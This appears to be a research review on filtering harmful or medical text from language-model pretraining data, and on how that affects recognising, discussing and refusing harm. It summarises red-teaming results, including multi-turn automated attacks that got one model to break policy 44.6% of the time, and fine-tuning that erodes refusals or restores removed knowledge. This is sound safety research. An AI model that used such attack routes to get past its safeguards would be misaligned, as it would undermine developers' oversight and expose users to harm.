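Models can sometimes infer what kind of source their data came from. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training a model to give 19th-century bird names made it act as if it lived in that century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* describes earlier experiments in which models absorbed more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones, after training on other text that confirmed what the reliable sources said. In both cases, the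 models relied on text that was in their training data. When a filter removes text, the remaining data may contain nothing that would let a model detect the gap.

No one appears to have published a test of whether a language model can correct its estimates for the filtering of its own training data, or a developed proposal for telling models what was filtered. The closest is an idea in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), which is about journals publishing successful trials more often than failed ones. The paper suggests comparing the share of positive results in several medical fields' publications with the actual success rates in trial registries, and checking whether models make larger errors in the fields where the two differ most. Larger errors there would suggest that models treat the published record as representative. The same method could work for filtering by a developer.

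Researchers could test this directly by training a model on a filtered corpus with known retention rates and asking it how common the removed subject was in the original collection. They could then put the rates in the prompt and ask again. In the fraud example, a model that reasoned correctly would raise its estimate from about 8.3% to about 30%. Models that can solve the puzzles above would probably succeed, since only simple arithmetic remains once the model has stated its first estimate.

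Putting the description of the filter in the training data instead would be more informative. The model would then have to combine two things it had learned separately, the frequency in the corpus and the rule that had changed it, with no reminder of either. Treutlein and colleagues tried something similar in 2024. They taught GPT-3.5 several arithmetic functions through examples alone, then asked it to combine them. The models beat the baseline by only 6% when applying one function to the result of another, and by 20% when adding or subtracting two functions. Current models might do much better, particularly if they can reason at length before answering, but they would still have to think of the filter when a question doesn't mention it.

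## Recognising harmful material

Users can still put harmful material in a prompt after a developer has deleted it from the training data. The model may then need to recognise whether the text is harmful or what kind of harm it contains. Online platforms use models this way to moderate posts, and an assistant needs the same ability to decide which requests to refuse.

Filtering seems to affect a model's ability to spot an unfamiliar subject differently from its ability to judge harm in familiar words. Suppose a filter has removed medicine from a corpus, and the model is tested on whether it can tell that a paragraph about tumours is medical. This test is easier than it looks, because the paragraph is full of words on which the model has had almost no training, and that alone sets it apart from a paragraph about football. The sentence "I know where you live" contains no such clue. A neighbour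 might write it when offering to drop off a parcel, and a stalker might write it as a threat. Every word in it is common in harmless text, so the model has to work out what the writer intends.

### Removing toxic text

The best-known evidence on how well models recognise harmful text comes from the 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters in the *Pretrainer's Guide*. Longpre and colleagues trained each model further on three labelled datasets: Social Bias Frames, which covers offensive posts and the stereotypes they imply; DynaHate, a deliberately difficult hate speech collection; and ToxiGen, which contains subtle hostility towards minorities. They then measured how often each model ranked a toxic text above a harmless one, so random guessing would score 50%.

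They also measured toxic output, this time without the further training. Each model generated 25 continuations of every prompt in a standard set, and Perspective scored them for toxicity. The table gives percentage changes from a model trained on all of C4. The last column averages results from many question-answering tests unrelated to toxicity.

| What the filter removed | Share of C4 kept | Identifying toxic text | Toxic output | Answering questions |
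|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic text | 92% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |
| Toxic text, threshold 0.95 | 98% | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Toxic text, threshold 0.9 | 95% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| Toxic text, threshold 0.7 | 86% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| Toxic text, threshold 0.5 | 76% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| Toxic text, threshold 0.3 | 61% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |
| Low-quality text, threshold 0.975 | 91% | −0.1 | +7.3 | +2.5 |
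| Low-quality text, threshold 0.7 | 46% | +1.8 | +9.6 | +0.7 |
| Highest-quality text | 73% | −0.9 | +9.7 | −3.1 |

Removing toxic text made the models less toxic but also worse at identifying toxicity, even after 10,000 steps of further training, each on 128 labelled examples. Among the toxicity filters, the best for identification was the one that deleted the least toxic documents, those that Perspective scored below 0.06. This raised the share of toxic text in what remained.

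Most of the loss came at the strictest threshold, and most of that came from DynaHate, where the score on the last round of examples fell from 84.2% to 75.6%. Scores fell by 1.8 points on Social Bias Frames and by only 0.9 on ToxiGen. The difficulty of the texts alone doesn't seem to explain this difference, because ToxiGen is also meant to be hard.

Having less data could explain some of the loss, but other results from Longpre and colleagues suggest that it isn't the main cause. The strictest quality filter deleted more than half of C4, yet identification improved. They also removed one source at a time from the Pile, a corpus of 22 sources. Leaving out code and mathematics removed 19% of the data and raised identification by 0.2%. Leaving out books removed only 7% of the data but lowered identification by 1.3%. Books scored higher for toxicity, profanity and sexual content than any other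 part of the Pile.

Books also help explain why quality filtering raised toxic output. They tend to be well edited and often contain swearing and sex, and toxic documents in general scored higher for quality than non-toxic ones. A quality filter can therefore raise the share of toxic text, and the one Stranisci and Hardmeier tested did. But this doesn't explain everything, because deleting the highest-quality text also raised toxic output, and made models worse at identifying toxic text.

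Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, because repeating the training would have been too expensive, so small individual changes in the table deserve little weight. They report two different scores on Social Bias Frames for the model trained on all of C4, 91.2% in one place and 93.1% in another. The caption for the quality-filter results also states that quality filtering reduces identification, which contradicts the numbers below it. The order of the results is more persuasive, because each stricter toxicity threshold lowered the average identification score further, both in C4 and in the Pile.

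### Adding toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text instead of deleting it, so the corpus did not shrink. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed 20 billion tokens of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with hardly any rules. They increased the 4chan data in steps of 5% up to 25% and trained two models for each mixture.

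As the share of 4chan posts grew, the models got steadily better at classifying ToxiGen texts as toxic or non-toxic. Li and colleagues also fitted a separate toxicity probe to each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. With 25% 4chan posts, the probes' average accuracy was higher by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval). This improvement was small but uneven, and the model trained with 4chan posts had more heads with especially accurate probes.

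Those heads are useful for steering, which changes a model's behaviour while it generates text. Probes find the direction in which a head's activations differ between toxic and harmless text, and steering pushes the activations towards the harmless side. Li and colleagues steered the 30 best heads at several strengths. The table gives the average toxicity of the output for ToxiGen prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text, which shows how much the steering damaged the model.

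| Training data | Steering | Toxicity of output | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan was more toxic, as expected. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the C4 model under strong steering, and it lost much less of its ability to predict ordinary text. Strong steering, which produced the 2.6, did more damage to the 4chan model. Adding more than 10% 4chan data made steering less effective again, though the steered models still wrote less toxic text than the steered C4 model.

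Post-training gave mixed results. After direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, toxicity was 38.9 for the model trained on C4 alone and 27.5 for the one trained with 10% 4chan data. After ordinary training on example answers, the scores were closer, at 39.3 and 37.6. Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 automatically generated prompts designed to produce harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the C4 model and 38.5% against the model with 4chan data, a difference of 15 prompts, which could be chance.

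Another problem is that Li and colleagues held the clean data constant, so the models with more 4chan text also trained for longer, on up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion. They compared models at equal numbers of tokens only on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, where toxic text made little difference. 4chan also contains slang and quarrels as well as abuse, so the models might have improved at recognising toxicity just by learning how people talk on forums.

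Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, separated the effect of abuse from the effect of forum style. They took OLMo 1B near the end of its pretraining and repeated the last 4 billion tokens, replacing about 5% of them with Reddit posts that had failed the toxicity filter used for OLMo's own corpus. In one version they kept only the harmless sentences from those posts. That model became better at predicting harmless Reddit text, but probes of its activations were no better at detecting toxicity than before. Keeping the toxic sentences too improved the probes. They ran each version three times, with the same amount of training for all. The comparison isn't perfect, because the version with only harmless sentences included less Reddit text (97 million tokens against 212 million).

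The most useful result came from a model that read the toxic sentences without being trained to write them, as in one version of the medical experiment described earlier. It was still trained to predict the harmless sentences that followed. Probes detected toxicity better in this model than in the one given ordinary training on everything, and it wrote much less toxic text. Reading some abuse apparently helps a model learn to recognise it, even without practice at writing it. The same method taught a model facts about invented authors while reducing how often it wrote their names, which appeared in 4% of its answers, compared with 34% after ordinary training. Fully correct answers also fell, from 28% to 21%.

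### Superposition and entanglement

Li and colleagues explain their results with superposition, a hypothesis about how networks store many concepts in a limited space. A network turns a text into a list of numbers, which marks a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Concepts often correspond to directions in this space. But a space of M dimensions has room for only M directions at right angles to each other, so if a network represents more than M concepts, some of their directions must overlap.

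They call the overlap entanglement. If v_i is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of concept i, then

entanglement of i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| for any other concept j

The product v_i · v_j is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point the same way. The formula ignores the sign because arrows pointing in opposite directions still lie on the same line.

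One concept can be more distinct if others are closer together. For example, if the lines for three concepts in a flat plane are spread evenly, they cross at 60 degrees and each concept has an entanglement of 0.5. If two lines are only 20 degrees apart and the third is as far from both as possible, the third concept has an entanglement of 0.17, but the other two each have 0.94.

Crowding makes a concept harder to detect and change. Suppose the direction for toxicity has a cosine of 0.9 with the direction for political argument. A probe for toxicity would then respond to heated but harmless debates, and moving the activations one unit away from toxicity would also move them 0.9 units away from political argument.

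To test whether rare concepts get crowded, Li and colleagues trained tiny transformers with only four dimensions. The data followed three rules, each of which put the same four symbols in a different repeating order. This gave 12 distinct sequences to represent. However a network arranges 12 directions in four dimensions, the most entangled of them must reach at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) · M)) = √(8/44) ≈ 0.43

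In practice, the average was about 0.8. When the data contained few sequences from one of the rules, those sequences had higher entanglement than the rest. As the researchers added more of them, their entanglement fell towards the level of the others. The researchers repeated each mixture with ten random starting points.

If toxicity behaves like the rare sequences, a model trained on very clean text would represent it in almost the same direction as some more common concept. This would explain why steering the C4 model did more damage for a given reduction in toxicity. But Li and colleagues didn't measure entanglement in the billion-parameter models, where the number of concepts is unknown. The hypothesis predicts the better probes and easier steering, but so do other explanations.

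*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern for facts. Models tend to represent a relation, such as the one between France and Paris, more cleanly as a single direction or simple transformation when the two terms appear together more often in the pretraining data. This correlation was strong and held throughout pretraining, so it doesn't just reflect the model's overall ability. It doesn't establish causation, however, and it concerns facts such as capitals rather than abuse.

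### Removing medicine one token at a time

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed a subject, medicine, rather than a tone. They defined medicine to include symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and neurology, but not psychology, public health or childcare. To find the medical tokens, they labelled a sample using 600 of a larger model's internal features that respond to medical text, then trained a small classifier on the labels. The classifier's output differed from the labels on about 11% of tokens.

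About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token, but the document classifier flagged only 18% of documents as medical. At least 59% of the original documents therefore had some medical content but survived document filtering. Only half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical, so deleting those documents also removed a lot of non-medical text.

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. On two medical licensing and entrance exams, the largest filtered models scored close to random guessing, while their scores in unrelated subjects didn't noticeably change. Token filtering slightly reduced their performance in biology.

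Despite this lack of knowledge, the filtered models could tell medical text from other text. Rathi and Radford trained probes to classify single tokens as medical or not, and the probes were only slightly less accurate for filtered models than for unfiltered ones. The gap was largest for small models trained with token filtering and closed as the models grew.

Telling one kind of medicine from another was much harder. The test used probes fitted to separate neurology papers from infectious disease papers on medRxiv, a site for medical research. Models trained with token filtering did substantially worse than unfiltered models. Those trained with document filtering did better than the token-filtered ones, presumably because so many medical words remained in their training data. All the models could still separate either specialty from non-medical text about equally well. This comparison used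 only models of 61 million parameters, which is a serious limitation given how much size changed the other results.

Rathi and Radford also turned the largest models into simple chat assistants, asked them common health questions, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge the answers. Token filtering hurt the answers more than document filtering did, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for how much. According to the text, answers became four times less relevant and coherent and ten times less correct. The figure caption gives a factor of three for relevance and coherence, and up to 20 for correctness. The different versions of token filtering might explain some of this discrepancy. In both sets of figures, correctness fell much more than relevance and coherence.

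The sample answers show the difference. When asked how adults get botulism, a kind of food poisoning, the document-filtered model wrote about food poisoning but named the wrong organisms as the cause. The model that had read medical tokens without learning to predict them named bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The model whose corpus had placeholders instead of medical tokens wrote repetitively about cell division. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three treated "cold" as a temperature rather than an illness.

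A fluent false answer about health may be worse than none, so Rathi and Radford tried teaching the chat models to refuse health questions. They trained each model to decline these in a single sentence and answer ordinary requests normally, repeated this three times, and then tested it on new questions. The model trained with placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model that had received the medical tokens as input refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. When the models had to produce a special refusal marker instead of a sentence, the pattern was similar, but the document-filtered model did somewhat better.

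Since no model can refuse more than 100% of questions, the unfiltered model must have refused at most half of them. A competent assistant can easily learn to decline health questions, so the training was probably too light for a model of this size. With more training, the advantage of token removal might disappear.

### Unfamiliar subjects and fine distinctions

Filtering made models worse at identifying abuse but made one of them better at refusing medical questions. Rathi and Radford attribute the medical result to the refusal task, which only required separating tokens the models had been trained on from tokens they hadn't. That distinction doesn't help with toxicity, because most of the words in an abusive message also occur in harmless text that survives the filter.

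This fits the order of the refusal results. Placeholders kept medical tokens out of the training data almost completely, so a health question looked very unusual to that model. Reading without prediction made the words somewhat familiar, and document filtering left them scattered through most of the corpus. The more thoroughly the filter removed the words, the easier it was to teach the model to refuse questions containing them. It also fits the trouble with neurology and infectious disease, since both are unfamiliar and the model can't use unfamiliarity to tell them apart.

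Unfamiliarity is easy to detect partly because the evidence adds up over a passage. Suppose a filtered model's loss is one unit higher per token on medical text than on other text, and the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of three. A single token is weak evidence. But if the losses are independent, the average over 100 tokens has a standard deviation of only 0.3, so the gap is more than three standard deviations. Whether a passage is a threat, by contrast, may depend on a single word or on who is writing to whom.

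Researchers have found signs of familiarity in other kinds of model. According to *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), most methods for spotting unknown objects in pictures assume that familiar features will be missing, which is called the familiarity hypothesis. The paper's own method works better by also using information that the network has learned to suppress. In language models, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes internal features of Gemma 2 2B that respond differently to known and unknown names, and tests them on an invented plant called Glibberthorn. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (2024) also looks for signs that a model has seen a question in training, but notes that outsiders rarely know what the training data contained. Studying models trained on deliberately filtered corpora avoids that problem.

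These findings don't show that a model can identify what is missing from its corpus. In each case, researchers used labelled examples to find the signal, which appears only once the unfamiliar text is in the prompt. The signal also doesn't indicate whether text is harmful. A model that refused all unfamiliar text would decline a question about a rare musical instrument but answer a threatening letter written in everyday English.

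One result fits this explanation less well. Wang and colleagues found that models that read toxic sentences without learning to predict them gave better probes than models trained the ordinary way. Rathi and Radford report that token filtering made probes worse at separating two medical specialties, and one of their versions used the same method. The surrounding text may explain the difference. A harmless reply to an insult often reveals that it was an insult, so learning to predict the reply teaches the model something about the insult. The non-medical words around a disease's name may reveal little about which specialty it belongs to.

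The claim that fine distinctions need examples is also too strong if it means examples in pretraining. In the *Pretrainer's Guide*, models whose pretraining data went through the strictest toxicity filter still ranked toxic text as more toxic than harmless text about 84% of the time on average, compared with 89% for the model trained on all of C4. They had evidently learned most of what they needed from labelled examples in later training and from whatever abuse the filter missed. This is consistent with EleutherAI's suspicion that filtering works poorly against general tendencies, which a model can pick up from very little text.

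The losses in small models look less alarming when current assistants are considered. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) fitted probes to chat models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. On new requests, the probes separated harmful from harmless almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.998 out of 1. These scores don't measure the effect of filtering, because the study had no unfiltered versions to compare and post-training had taught the models this distinction. Openly harmful requests are also easier to classify than the disguised hostility in DynaHate. Still, a filter could measurably affect a model of 1.5 billion parameters but make little practical difference to a much larger one with good post-training.

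The most direct way to test whether fine distinctions require examples in pretraining would be to use larger models. They wouldn't if a model with billions of parameters and no medical tokens in its corpus could separate neurology from infectious disease as well as an unfiltered one, using the same labelled examples. Rathi and Radford's results leave the outcome uncertain. Larger models closed the gap in telling medical text from other text, but filtering also did more damage to their medical ability.

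The toxicity experiments lack a comparison with random deletion. If deleting text at random reduced a model's ability to identify toxic text as much as the toxicity filter does, the loss of toxic examples wouldn't explain the drop. Similarly, if adding polite forum discussion helped as much as adding the same amount of 4chan data, the toxic content wouldn't explain the improvement.

Removing two subjects from the training data would test the explanation based on unfamiliarity. Researchers could remove medicine and sailing from a corpus, train a model on the rest, and teach it to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. If the model is responding to unfamiliar words, it should start refusing questions about sailing too. If it refuses only the medical questions, it can tell apart two subjects it has never read about, and the explanation would be wrong. Rathi and Radford expect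 that filtering won't allow separate control over several removed subjects, but they base this on probes for their smallest models and haven't tested it with refusals.

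## Whether a model must learn about harm to discuss it and refuse it

A history of race riots and a post urging readers to start one may share much of their vocabulary, but only the post is an attempt to cause harm. Critics of filtering argue that a model needs harmful text to learn what harm looks like. The strength of that argument depends largely on whether the model can learn this from texts that discuss harm, like the history, or also needs texts like the post.

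### Discussing harm and committing it

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages into safe, topical and toxic. Safe pages don't involve harm, topical pages discuss it, as news reports, academic studies and health advice do, and toxic pages promote it or help people cause it. A policy debate about drugs is topical, for example, while a detailed guide to financial fraud is toxic. In the web corpora the paper covers, 3.4% to 10.6% of the content was topical and 2.1% to 4.1% was toxic. A filter that deleted everything about harm would therefore probably remove more topical content than toxic content.

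A survivor's memoir is topical, because the author describes abuse without promoting it. But some passages may be as graphic as anything a filter targets. A filter that scores a whole document by its worst passage would delete the book.

A history of a massacre contains hateful language when it quotes the speeches that incited the killing. Mendu and colleagues found that pages like this, which report hatred without endorsing it, were hard for their classifiers to label correctly. Their GPT-4o-based classifier detected 79% of all toxic pages but only 61% of those involving hate and violence. They also used its labels to train a smaller model that needs little enough compute to run on a whole corpus. That model detected 44% of the toxic hate and violence pages, and 41% of the pages it flagged in that category were not toxic.

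A moderation manual lists slurs and threats along with the reasons for removing them, so a lot of its wording could come from abusive posts. It may also be the best text for teaching a model to tell abusive posts from acceptable ones, since it gives a verdict and an explanation for every example.

A quoted threat is the hardest case. "I know where you live" is toxic in the original message but topical in a report of a trial, so a classifier given only that sentence cannot label both uses correctly.

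These categories depend on the writer's intent, not on what a reader could do with the text. Mendu and colleagues count tutorials on ethical hacking as topical, though a criminal could follow one, and they would count a racist rant as toxic even if it contained nothing that would help anyone commit a crime. A developer worried about weapons would therefore draw the line differently from one worried about abuse.

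### The argument for keeping harmful text

The argument has three premises:

1. To discuss a harm usefully, or to refuse to assist with it, a model must recognise it.
2. Recognising a harm requires exposure to it in pretraining.
3. Later training can't supply that exposure as well.

In the three premises, "exposure" could mean exposure to toxic pages or to pages that discuss harmful topics. If the second kind is enough, a developer could accept all three premises and still delete the toxic pages, so the conclusion that harmful text should stay in the corpus would not follow.

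### Whether refusing requires recognition

The first premise is hard to dispute when applied to discussing harm. A model can't advise someone who is receiving threats unless it can recognize the threats.

A model must also recognise harmful requests if it is to refuse them and remain useful. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes an analyst who asks a model to summarise reports of an accident at a chemical plant, then asks how to cause one. Refusing both requests is easy, but the analyst needs a model that refuses only the second. *Optimus* (2025) relies on the link between refusal and recognition when it uses refusals by Meta's Llama 2 chat models to classify text as toxic.

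One objection is that a model doesn't need to refuse what it can't do. If a filter has removed the facts about a nerve agent from the training data, a model that agrees to help make it will produce nothing useful. Tests that count how often a model complies would record this as a failure, even though the answer is harmless. A separate classifier can also screen for harmful requests, so the model may not need to recognise them.

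OpenAI now trains its models to make their answers safe instead of deciding only whether to refuse, because a model often can't tell what a user intends. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone asking how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person may be planning a show or a bomb. The model still has to recognise harm, but in its own answer more than in the user's intentions.

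A model's ignorance also stops protecting against misuse once the missing facts appear in a prompt, as in EleutherAI's test with the abstracts, or in search results. The first premise therefore holds for most assistants in use today, unless another system recognises harm for them.

### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of deleting harmful text from training data and of rewriting it. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the corpus. After the same post-training, which included examples of refusals, all the models refused nearly all harmful requests.

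The differences appeared only after a little more training on school mathematics problems, which weakened the refusals even though the problems contain nothing harmful. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests, and their average scores on nine general tests. Each row after the second adds material to the row above.

| Pretraining data | Complied with harmful requests | General tests |
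|---|---|---|
| All the text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | – |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Filtering alone made the model comply with harmful requests more often. Maini and colleagues suggest that the model didn't learn how to respond to unsafe patterns because filtering had removed them from its training data. This is possible, but the difference is only five points and apparently comes from one model of each kind. The filtered model's post-training also included harmful requests. The test measured whether the models complied, not whether their answers would have helped anyone.

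The filter was also very strict. It kept only text that two classifiers both scored 0, so it must have deleted many non-toxic pages on the topic along with the toxic ones. We therefore can't conclude from the result that the model needed the toxic pages.

Another language model rewrote passages with scores of 1 to 3 in formats such as classroom lectures and podcasts. One original was a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynching was a painful part of the country's history.

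Maini and colleagues say that rewriting preserves the essential facts, but the published opening of this conversation leaves out the town, the year, the number of victims and the fact that such postcards were popular souvenirs. Scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, were 35.2% with all the text, 34.6% after filtering and 33.0% with the rewritten text added. These differences may be due to chance, but they don't suggest that rewriting restored lost facts.

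Maini and colleagues turned text with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. They then turned the dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. In their results, the articles lowered compliance by 5.1 points, the dialogues by 8.5 and the rewritten text by 10.2, although Maini and colleagues credit the articles with the largest gain.

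The model that learned from rewritten harmful text, refusals and lessons complied about half as often as the one trained on all the original text. This is evidence against the second premise if "exposure" means toxic text as people wrote it, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that a model needs to read about harm in some form. The refusal dialogues are direct practice for the test, so their effect may have little to do with recognizing harm. The gain from rewriting is better evidence, though a comparison with rewritten harmless text would make it stronger.

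Rewriting also changes what the model learns about the world. If every request for help with a fraud in the rewritten data meets a polite refusal, a model that learned this pattern would overestimate how often people refuse such requests. Its stories about crime might be less realistic, and it might underestimate how easily swindlers find accomplices. The reported tests don't measure these effects.

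Some developers rewrite toxic text because deleting it all would leave them with too little data. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) deals with public-domain text, which is scarce, so it keeps most of the text and provides prompts for generating new training data from the toxic parts.

### Labelling harmful text

Developers can also keep harmful text in the training data and label it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared this with deletion in models of 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The researchers tried to stop the models from writing toxic text, revealing personal information and breaking Python's style rules. To label the data, they put a marker before each sentence or line of code to show whether it was acceptable. When the trained model generated text, they put the "acceptable" marker first.

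Labelling cut the average toxicity score of the output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Deletion was the best or second-best method on all three tasks, but for personal information and Python style it reduced the models' general ability more than any other method. The comparison wasn't quite even, because deletion removed whole documents while labelling marked single sentences or lines.

The selection formula helps explain why labelling can work. In the earlier example, a filter deleted 240 of 300 texts about investment fraud and 35 of 700 others. Suppose the developer labels those 275 texts "unacceptable" instead. Fraud makes up 8.3% of the 725 acceptable texts, so a model prompted with the "acceptable" marker would write about fraud as rarely as a filtered one. But the model also learns that 27.5% of all texts are unacceptable and that 87% of those describe fraud. Combining these figures gives the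 original rate of 30%. Labelling therefore changes what the model writes without hiding how the texts were selected, although the model might state the lower rate if the marker is present when someone asks.

Maini and colleagues also used labels, inserting a special tag throughout harmful text during pretraining. As the finished model wrote, a search procedure discarded the half of possible continuations most likely to lead to the tag. Combined with the rewritten text, refusals and lessons, this lowered compliance after the mathematics training from 20.0% to about 8%. This version put the original harmful text back into training, so it is some evidence for keeping such text if it is labeled. But the search may account for much of the improvement.

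### Whether later training is enough

Adding the tags only after ordinary pretraining left compliance at about 30%. Maini and colleagues conclude that the tags have to be part of pretraining. However, the model with 8% compliance had apparently also been pretrained on the rewritten text, refusals and lessons, while the model with 30% compliance had not, so the timing of the tags isn't the only difference between them.

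In a cleaner comparison, Korbak and colleagues trained some models with labels from the start and others with labels only in the second half of the data. For personal information, the average score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout and 0.0018 with late labels. Labels from the start worked better even though the late labels covered half of all training, far more than post-training normally does.

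Both studies suggest that lessons about harm work better if they begin in pretraining. They don't establish that pretraining must include raw harmful text. The model trained on all the original text had as much exposure to such text as any, yet after the mathematics training it complied with 38.8% of harmful requests.

A model can also lose the habit of refusing without losing the ability to recognise harm. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, one of the probing studies described earlier, found that models refused less after harmless further training, but probes could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The mathematics problems may have had the same effect on the models of Maini and colleagues. If so, their experiment shows how fragile refusals are, but provides little evidence about whether later training can teach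 a model to recognise harm.

Post-training seems to have been enough for a model that nobody trains further, since every version refused nearly all requests after it. The third premise therefore matters most for open-weight models and for services that let customers train a model on their own data.

### Why Meta filtered lightly, and what it does now

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta excluded some sites with a lot of personal information from the training data but did not remove toxic text. Meta said this made the model more useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech and avoided the "accidental demographic erasure sometimes caused by over-scrubbing". It also reported that models trained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer examples in safety training, but gave no figures.

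There may have been little toxic text to remove. HateBERT, retrained on ToxiGen, gave only about 0.2% of Llama 2's training documents an average toxicity score of 0.5 or more. The true share is probably higher, because averaging over a document's lines can hide one abusive passage and because the classifier mainly detects hate speech. When Mendu and colleagues tested HateBERT on a wider range of harms, it found only 29% of the toxic pages.

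Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) attributes the model's refusals on subjects such as biological and chemical weapons to "pretraining data filtering, safety-focused post-training, and system-level guardrails". This only partly reverses Meta's earlier position, because its rationale against filtering Llama 2's training data concerned toxic text rather than weapons.

Ignorance can't explain Muse Spark's refusals. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the deployed system refused 98.0% of 501 requests about dangerous biology. Yet the model scored 88.4% on WMDP-Bio, the exam EleutherAI used, close to the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta judged that the model would probably be "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons without its safeguards. Either the filter removed little of what the exam covers or the model acquired the knowledge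 some other way.

Muse Spark's refusals have weaknesses. Meta found that it refused 8.0% of the harmless requests in one test, compared with about 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Automated attackers that adapted over several turns of conversation got it to break Meta's content policy 44.6% of the time. These attacks covered many kinds of harm, not just weapons.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) also describes training the model on the reasons behind safety rules, so that it can handle cases the rules don't cover. This resembles the moral lessons in *Safety Pretraining*, but Meta doesn't report how much this training contributes. Meta says that most of its training data has no labels, and that the labels it does use may indicate safety.

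### Knowledge and propensities

Filters for toxic and generally harmful text sometimes left models easier to attack, unlike EleutherAI's biology filter. EleutherAI suspects this is because deletion works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. Being rude requires no particular fact that a filter could remove.

EleutherAI's own experiments support the first half. Its filtered models still resisted relearning the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. For the second half, EleutherAI tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered ones weren't consistently harder to corrupt by further training. They were also vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of the unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's difficulty in filtering blackmail out of post-training data is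 also consistent with the second half.

The protein experiments suggest that even deleted knowledge may be recoverable. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance of their largest model with about $80 of computing time. Protein sequences are available in public databases, though, while good text on weapons is harder to find. EleutherAI notes that the WMDP datasets and exams cost over $200,000 to make, and suggests that data may be the main obstacle for an attacker.

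The claim about propensities is too strong if it means that deletion has no effect on them. The strictest toxicity filter that Longpre and colleagues tried halved toxic output, and deletion was among the best methods that Korbak and colleagues tested. Filtering can make a model less toxic in ordinary use without making it resistant to someone trying to provoke it. EleutherAI's hypothesis fits the evidence better as a claim about that resistance.

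The studies also measured different things. EleutherAI tested whether the model knew the facts, while Maini and colleagues tested whether it agreed to help. A filtered model could lack the facts but still agree to help, then give a useless answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to run both tests on the same models.

### Fraud, grooming and propaganda

The distinction between knowledge and propensities is harder to apply when knowing a pattern can help a model both cause harm and guard against it. EleutherAI offers its hypothesis as speculation, and its experiments covered only biology.

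The general patterns of fraud, such as demands for secrecy, false urgency and promises of guaranteed returns, appear in bank warnings, court reports and novels as well as in swindlers' guides, so deleting the guides would leave most of this knowledge in the corpus. Deleting the warnings too would harm potential victims, who are more likely than swindlers to need an explanation of how a scam works. But a working method for getting past one bank's identity checks is precise and rare, so the hypothesis predicts that a filter could remove it with little effect on the model's other knowledge. A useful filter would therefore remove such details without removing the whole subject. Anthropic makes a similar point about science, where the same information can serve legitimate and harmful purposes, and says it is an open question how well targeted filtering can work.

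Researchers could test this by training three models on equal amounts of text: one on everything, one without the guides, and one without either the guides or the warnings. They would then measure how well each model spots scams in ordinary messages and, in a controlled setting, how convincingly it writes them. If the model trained without the guides spotted scams as well as the model trained on everything, the case for keeping the guides would be weak. If it also wrote equally convincing scams, deleting the guides would have achieved little.

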